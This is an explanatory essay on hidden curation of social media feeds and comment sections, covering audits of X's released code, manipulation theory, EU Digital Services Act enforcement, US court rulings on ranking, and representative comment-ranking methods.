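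Police searched X's Paris offices in February 2026, and Musk did not attend an interview in April. In May the prosecutor opened a judicial investigation, which puts judges in charge, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The suspected offences include falsifying the operation of a data-processing system and several that concern X's chatbot, Grok. The claim that X tampered with its algorithm is still an allegation, and neither the investigation nor X's refusal to hand over the algorithm proves it.

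### How outsiders detect intervention

Each method of detection can reveal some interventions and miss others.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks | Who ordered a change and why | Changes that only a few loyal people know about |
| Published code | Which mechanisms exist | Settings and models the company keeps back |
| Test accounts | What the software offers to a known profile | What real users see, and why the software favours it |
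| Donated data | What real people saw | People who don't volunteer, and feeds that nobody recorded |
| Breaks in time series | When engagement or views changed | The cause, and small or gradual changes |

Published code gives an incomplete picture of how a platform ranks posts. Twitter released part of its ranking code on 31 March 2023, which Robison (2023) describes as unusual because many internet companies keep their algorithms secret. But that release can't establish what Twitter's engineers were running in February. In X's 2025 release, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where working code depended on something X had left out. All 30 ranking weights were set to zero by default, with the real values stored elsewhere.

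The 2025 release also contained old code that no longer ran. It referred to 36 missing settings, which a careless auditor could have mistaken for hidden controls. Live code can be ambiguous too. Bekavac and Mayer found that Grok, when switched on, labels posts as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label does not affect recommendations, and the rest of the release is consistent with this. But the software can record how many posts of each kind a user sees, and outsiders can't tell what unreleased systems do with that record.

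Counting views from outside has a different weakness, because a large dataset may contain little independent information. A video's view count at three o'clock is almost the same as at two o'clock, so Ibrahim and Girmay's 173,050 hourly records of videos on the three subjects they studied were worth only about 960 separate observations. Those videos came from a few dozen accounts. When they treated every record as independent, the difference in reach between the sides looked overwhelming. To test this method, they assigned accounts to sides at random, so that any difference had to be due to chance. The method still produced a significant difference 95% of the time. Comparing whole accounts did so about 4% of the time, close to the expected 5%.

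Ordinary users often rely on similar comparisons. Ibrahim and Girmay cite an American survey in which 44% of people who believed a platform had secretly limited their reach had inferred this from a drop in engagement. Normal variation can also cause such a drop.

Combining methods helps auditors, who can learn from a leak which mechanism to look for and then use donated feeds to check whether it affected real people. The strongest evidence would come from the platform's own logs or from an experiment on the platform, but both usually require the company's cooperation. Bagchi and colleagues, for example, needed data from Meta to estimate the effect of its emergency ranking measures in 2020.

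### What the known cases leave out

The number of documented cases is a poor guide to how common undisclosed intervention is, because nobody knows what share of interventions outsiders discover. Five known cases would mean about six interventions if outsiders discover four in every five, but about 500 if they discover one in 100. That share probably differs between companies.

The known cases are also likely to be unusual. About 80 people worked on the problem with Musk's posts, and the result filled users' screens. Six people spoke to Forbes about heating. A small change to one weight needs fewer people and is less noticeable, so it is more likely to stay secret. The speed of discovery varies too. The boosting of Musk's posts became public within two days, while the guidance that may have excluded popular topics from Facebook's list became public at least ten months after the company dropped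 it.

The known cases also don't prove that many others exist. TikTok users noticed real problems in January 2026, but an outage probably caused most of them. Guinaudeau and the other academics warn that false accusations can encourage misconduct, because a company that expects to be accused anyway has less to lose by doing what people suspect. They call this the "Suspect's Dividend".

### The case for some secrecy

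Companies argue that they must keep parts of their ranking algorithms secret so that spammers and organised campaigns cannot exploit them. Bekavac and Mayer, who criticise the gaps in X's code release, accept that fully disclosing moderation rules or safety thresholds would help such groups evade them. If a site demotes any account that posts more than 50 links a day, a spammer who knows the limit can post 49 from each of several accounts. The worry is realistic, since much of the commentary on X's 2025 code consists of blog posts about how to reach more people.

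This argument justifies hiding a spam threshold much better than it justifies hiding the interventions described here. A spammer gains nothing from knowing that Musk's posts have a special multiplier. Publishing the criteria for heating might lead creators to tailor their videos to them, but admitting that staff heat videos would not have that effect. Telling people which group of TikTok's safety experiment they were in might have changed their behaviour, which could justify withholding that detail but not hiding the experiment itself.

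## Who should decide the order, and what disclosure can do

If a city forum secretly moved comments supporting street cameras to the top for a month, and a study later found that nobody had changed their mind, many users would still feel wronged. They would object to what the forum did to them, however small its effect.

### Manipulation as hidden influence

To explain what is wrong with such influence, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, 2019) define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people are unaware of it and could not easily discover it if they tried. Persuasion gives people reasons to consider, and coercion leaves them no reasonable alternative, but in both cases they usually know what is happening.

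Applied to curation, the argument runs as follows:

1. People can allow for an influence on their decisions only if they know about it.
2. Secret curation influences what people read, and sometimes what they think or write, in ways they cannot easily discover.
3. It therefore bypasses their judgement, whether or not the outcome is good for them.

Conclusion: secret curation is manipulation.

Susser and colleagues write mostly about advertising, but one of their examples closely resembles a comment section. A cafeteria puts healthier food at eye level and keeps all other food on the shelves above and below. Susser and colleagues consider this plausibly manipulative because it relies on a bias that customers don't notice. A nutrition label also encourages people to eat better, but does so openly.

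Much curation doesn't meet their definition of manipulation. A labelled pin isn't hidden, and Facebook's 2018 ranking change seems to have spread outrage without anyone intending it. TikTok's heating fits better because staff deliberately promoted videos in a feed that users thought software had chosen for them. But it counts as manipulation only if it also exploited a weakness in users, such as a tendency to assume that whatever appears in the feed must be popular.

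*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether a technology reduces autonomy. In the Reddit experiment on post order, for example, position swayed some of the participants' choices, but content probably decided most of them, and it would be odd to say that they had lost control of what they read. Users could still make the weaker complaint that the platform hid something they would have wanted to know.

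### Why chronological order is not neutral

Defenders of ranking point out that a long discussion has to appear in some order, and that every order favours somebody, even newest first, which people often treat as neutral.

A newest-first feed favours people who post often. Suppose a user follows 20 accounts. One belongs to an activist who posts about street cameras every hour, and the other 19 post once a day. The activist supplies 24 of the day's 43 posts, or 56%. Anyone who wants equal prominence has to post as often. X's ranked feed, by contrast, has a rule that stops one author from filling the screen.

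Newest-first order also favours whoever posts last. If a newspaper closes comments after 24 hours, the last ten stay at the top for every later visitor, so a group that waits until the final minutes can occupy all ten places. This order doesn't necessarily bring better content either. In the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, chronological feeds showed people more posts from untrustworthy sources.

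An advantage of chronological order is that users can check it. If a post from three o'clock appears above one from four o'clock, something is wrong. The platform could still leave posts out, but it could not move one side's posts up without users being able to tell. So the defenders are right that influence is unavoidable, but this doesn't excuse hiding it.

### Letters pages and willing users

Newspaper editors have always selected readers' letters, and the rejected ones usually disappear. A forum that pins four comments and leaves the other 496 on the page is more generous to contributors. But readers of a letters page know that an editor chose the letters, and they all see the same page, so they can argue about whether the choice was fair. TikTok's users could not do this with heated videos. The comparison therefore justifies selection much better than it justifies secrecy. By the same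 reasoning, newspapers that keep their moderation guidelines confidential, as The New York Times does, are open to some criticism.

Americans' stated preferences only partly support another defence, that users want a curated feed. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* (2026) reports that 46% prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones, but among the heaviest users, 44% prefer algorithmic feeds and 38% chronological ones. Heavy users may have learned to value algorithmic feeds through experience, or people who dislike these feeds may spend less time on social media.

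Even someone who prefers a ranked feed has not agreed to every change a platform might make to it. Similarly, a customer who asks a bookseller for a recommendation wants the bookseller's judgement, and could reasonably object if they learned that a publisher had paid for the recommendation.

### When secret curation does good

Suppose a platform secretly demotes abusive comments. Debate becomes calmer, people who had stopped commenting return, and nobody notices the change. Is this wrong?

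Susser and colleagues argue that even well-meant manipulation does some harm, because it interferes with how people decide and not only with what they decide. They accept that a large enough benefit can justify the harm, as when manipulating someone is the only way to save their life, but they expect such cases to be rare.

In this case, the harm to readers' judgement seems small. People can probably weigh arguments about street cameras better without insults mixed in. But they also underestimate how hostile their neighbours are. A resident who sees only a calm forum may not understand why a councillor who supports the cameras has asked for police protection.

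The software's mistakes are a more serious problem. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which software for detecting incivility disproportionately flagged comments in African American English and comments about encounters with racism. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 comments are abusive. The software catches 90% of them, or 4,500, and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, or 1,900. Nearly 30% of the comments it demotes are then not abusive. If many of these come from the same group, that group's views become harder to find, and nobody will look for the mistakes without knowing that the software demotes comments.

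The platform also has less need to keep this practice secret than it does a spam threshold. If it announced that its software demotes abuse, some people would disguise their insults, but others would presumably write fewer, and authors could challenge mistakes. Demoting abuse is still useful when the platform discloses it, and much of the harm comes from keeping the demotion secret.

### The European Union's Digital Services Act

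In the EU, secret demotion of this kind is generally illegal. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms that demote a post for breaking the rules to tell its author. Several of its other articles concern curation.

| Article | What it requires | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Giving authors reasons for removing or demoting a post that is illegal or breaks the service's terms | Services that host users' content |
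| 27 | Explaining the main parameters of a recommender system, and any options for changing them, in plain language | Online platforms, except small ones |
| 34 and 35 | Assessing and reducing serious risks, including those to civic discourse and elections | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| 38 | Offering at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling | The same large services |
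| 40 | Giving regulators and eligible researchers access to data | The same large services |

A recommender system is software that selects or orders what users see, so the term covers ranked feeds. The act does not prescribe a fair order. Under Article 38, the alternative to a personalised feed need not be chronological, because a list of the country's most popular videos would also avoid profiling. The platform can keep its personalised feed as the default. Article 27 also leaves room for omissions, because a company might accurately describe the main parameters of its ranking without mentioning a special boost for one person's posts.

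Researchers' access to data has produced the clearest result so far. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failures on data access (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026, *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*). One failure was that X defined eligible researchers too narrowly. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026. X promised to screen applications faster, provide public data for free and stop forbidding eligible researchers to collect it automatically. It has six months to make these changes and must then submit an independent audit. The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of the audit arrangements, and the Commission clarified several points in response.

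The Commission has also begun to examine recommender systems. Its press release of 6 November 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, describes a "rabbit hole effect" in which people who watch videos about sadness, isolation or body image get more and more of them. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) explains that the finding rests on the duties to assess and reduce risks, and expects it to matter for other large platforms with similar feeds. Facebook and Instagram received preliminary findings in July over features that included personalised recommendations (MediaPost, *EU Commission*, 2026). A preliminary finding is an accusation that the company can answer before the Commission decides.

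The Commission went further with the online shop Temu, fining it €200 million. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, an overview for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, notes that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping. It had not properly examined risks specific to its own service, including whether its recommender system promoted illegal products.

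These cases concern mental health, compulsive use and illegal goods rather than slanted public debate. The act does cover debate, and in December 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over risks to elections after Romania annulled the first round of its presidential election. But showing that a shop sells illegal products is much easier than agreeing on what a fair political feed would contain.

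National courts can also enforce parts of the act. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court sided with the digital rights group Bits of Freedom and ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose a feed without profiling and keep that choice when they reopened the app. Otherwise, frequent users would have to choose it again many times a day.

Authors should also find it easier to contest decisions about their posts. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, dated 30 November 2026, gives Meta four months to provide accessible complaint systems on both platforms. This could help people whose posts Meta has demoted, if Meta tells them about the demotion.

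### Curation as protected speech in the United States

American law gives platforms much more freedom. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts, partly because Republican politicians believed the platforms suppressed conservatives. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged both laws.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. Writing for the majority, Justice Elena Kagan also gave guidance on feeds such as Facebook's, comparing a platform that selects and orders other people's posts to a newspaper editor, whose choices the First Amendment protects. A state may not override those choices merely because it wants a better balance of views, so a law requiring equal space for both sides of the street-camera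 debate would probably fail.

The Court did not decide whether ranking is protected when an algorithm responds only to users' behaviour, without applying any standards of the platform's own. Describing its ranking as editorial judgement therefore strengthens a platform's claim to protection, but makes it harder to present the feed as a neutral reflection of what users want.

Later rulings show that this protection can expose platforms to lawsuits. Section 230, a 1996 law, generally shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court reasoned that if recommendations are TikTok's own speech, the shield does not cover them. The mother of a ten-year-old who died after seeing videos of a "blackout challenge" could therefore pursue her case. Another appeals court took the opposite view of Facebook's algorithm in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025)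 and dismissed a lawsuit over a racist mass shooting. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), a third appeals court largely declined to block California's limits on personalised feeds for children, partly because whether a feed counts as expression depends on how it works.

In the United States, the First Amendment also limits compulsory disclosure. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court found that California had probably violated it by making platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The ruling does not rule out all disclosure laws, but American states have less freedom than the EU to make platforms explain their decisions.

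### Warning people about a slanted ranking

If people don't know about an influence, telling them seems the obvious remedy. Epstein and colleagues tested this in their 2017 search experiment with a banner naming the favoured candidate, either alone or with a mark beside each result. Four people had rated how strongly each web page favoured David Cameron or Ed Miliband, and the researchers chose 15 pages for each candidate.

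The table shows the growth in the number of people supporting the favoured candidate. The last column gives this growth in percentage points, assuming that half of the participants supported that candidate at the start.

| Warning | Growth in supporters | Approximate shift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 19.5 |
| Banner | 22.1% | 11 |
| Banner and marks | 13.8% | 7 |

The banner removed about 43% of the effect, and the banner with marks removed about 65%. The marks also led people to spend more time on lower results, especially around the 16th, where the marked pages began to favour the other candidate. The experiment did not test a general notice that "rankings may contain bias", which would not tell readers where to look.

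Yet even the detailed warning left a third of the effect in place. One possible reason, offered by Susser and colleagues, is that people can't neutralise manipulation just by knowing about it, because they also need to know who is doing it, how and why. Another is that participants spent most of their time on the first pages they opened and so learned more about one candidate.

Epstein and colleagues found that only alternating results, with one page for Cameron and then one for Miliband, eliminated the effect. This is almost true by definition, since such a ranking favours neither candidate, but it is still useful in practice to know that changing a slanted order works better than warning people about it. Alternation requires someone to decide what the sides are, so it suits a contest between two candidates better than a discussion in which people want cameras, better lighting, more police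 or lower taxes.

A warning also requires someone to detect the slant. A platform that slants its ranking on purpose is unlikely to announce it, so the researchers suggest an independent browser extension that could warn people. The extension would need software that can judge political bias reliably, and the extension's makers would also have some influence.

### Letting users choose their feed

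Letting users choose their feed gives them some control without requiring anyone to define a fair order. The evidence that this changes their politics is weak, since replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one had no detectable effect in the experiments on X, Facebook and Instagram.

The option might work better for new users, because switching the ranked feed on did shift X users' priorities. If new users started with a chronological feed, the ranked feed would have less chance to influence whom they followed. No experiment has tested this approach, which would also have the drawbacks of chronological order, such as more posts from activists who post constantly.

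Most people keep the default ranking, so whoever sets it still decides the order for them. Better ranking methods are therefore worth testing too, though the five in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced polarisation only slightly.

### Representative comment ranking

Sorting comments by approval lets readers decide the order, but a majority can then fill all the top places. Revel and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, propose justified representation, a safeguard from the theory of elections. Suppose a site has *n* readers and *k* top places. If at least *n*/*k* readers all approve of the same comment, then at least one of them must approve of a comment in the top places.

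For example, suppose 12 readers vote on comments about street cameras and the site shows three of the comments. Any group of 12/3 = 4 readers who approve of the same comment is large enough to count.

| Comment | Readers who approve | Three most approved | With justified representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras deter burglars | 1 to 7 | Shown | Shown |
| Cameras helped police in the next town | 1 to 7 | Shown | Shown |
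| Cameras cost very little | 1 to 7 | Shown | Not shown |
| Cameras invade people's privacy | 8 to 11 | Not shown | Shown |
| The city should repair its street lights | 12 | Not shown | Not shown |

Sorting by approval leaves readers 8 to 11 with no comment they approve of. Replacing one comment gives all four a comment they approve of, so the number of readers with at least one rises from 7 to 11. Total approvals fall from 21 to 18. Reader 12 is alone and is not entitled to a comment of their own choosing among those shown.

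The method uses no information about readers' political views, because the groups emerge from the votes. It can therefore find a division over street lighting that has nothing to do with party. But the guarantee is weak. If reader 8 also liked the comment about burglars, the original three comments would satisfy the guarantee even though readers 9, 10 and 11 approved of none of them.

Revel and colleagues tested the idea on comments about campus protests and the right to assemble. The comments came from two sessions, each with about 300 participants, on Remesh, a service organisations use to collect opinions. For each of ten questions, the researchers selected eight comments using three scores, with and without the guarantee. Their algorithm adds comments until every large enough group is represented, then fills the remaining places with the highest-scoring comments.

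| Score used to choose comments | People with no comment they approved of | With the guarantee | Approximate loss of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals (engagement) | 18% | 5% | 5% |
| Approval across left, centre and right | 15% | 4% | 6% |
| Software rating for qualities such as reasoning and respect | 4% | 2% | 15% |

Guaranteeing representation reduced the score only a little here because it required at most two of the eight places. Revel and colleagues also prove a limit on this loss when opinion is divided into a few groups and the members of each group all approve of the same comment. With eight places and three such groups, the selection keeps at least five eighths of the best possible score. Without such groups, the loss can be much greater.

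Surprisingly, the software rating satisfied the guarantee on all ten questions without any help, while the score designed to find agreement across political groups did so on only five. This may be because comments that show respect and give reasons appeal to many kinds of people. However, participants each voted on only a few comments, and Remesh's software predicted the rest of their votes. If Remesh's software tended to predict approval for longer comments, which also get higher ratings, the result would partly reflect those predictions.

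The researchers only rearranged old comments, so the test can't show how people would respond to the new order. A news site would also have to decide whose votes count, and likes are an imperfect measure of approval. A campaign with enough fake accounts could claim a place as a group. With eight places and 800 voters, it would need 100 accounts that all approved of the same comment.
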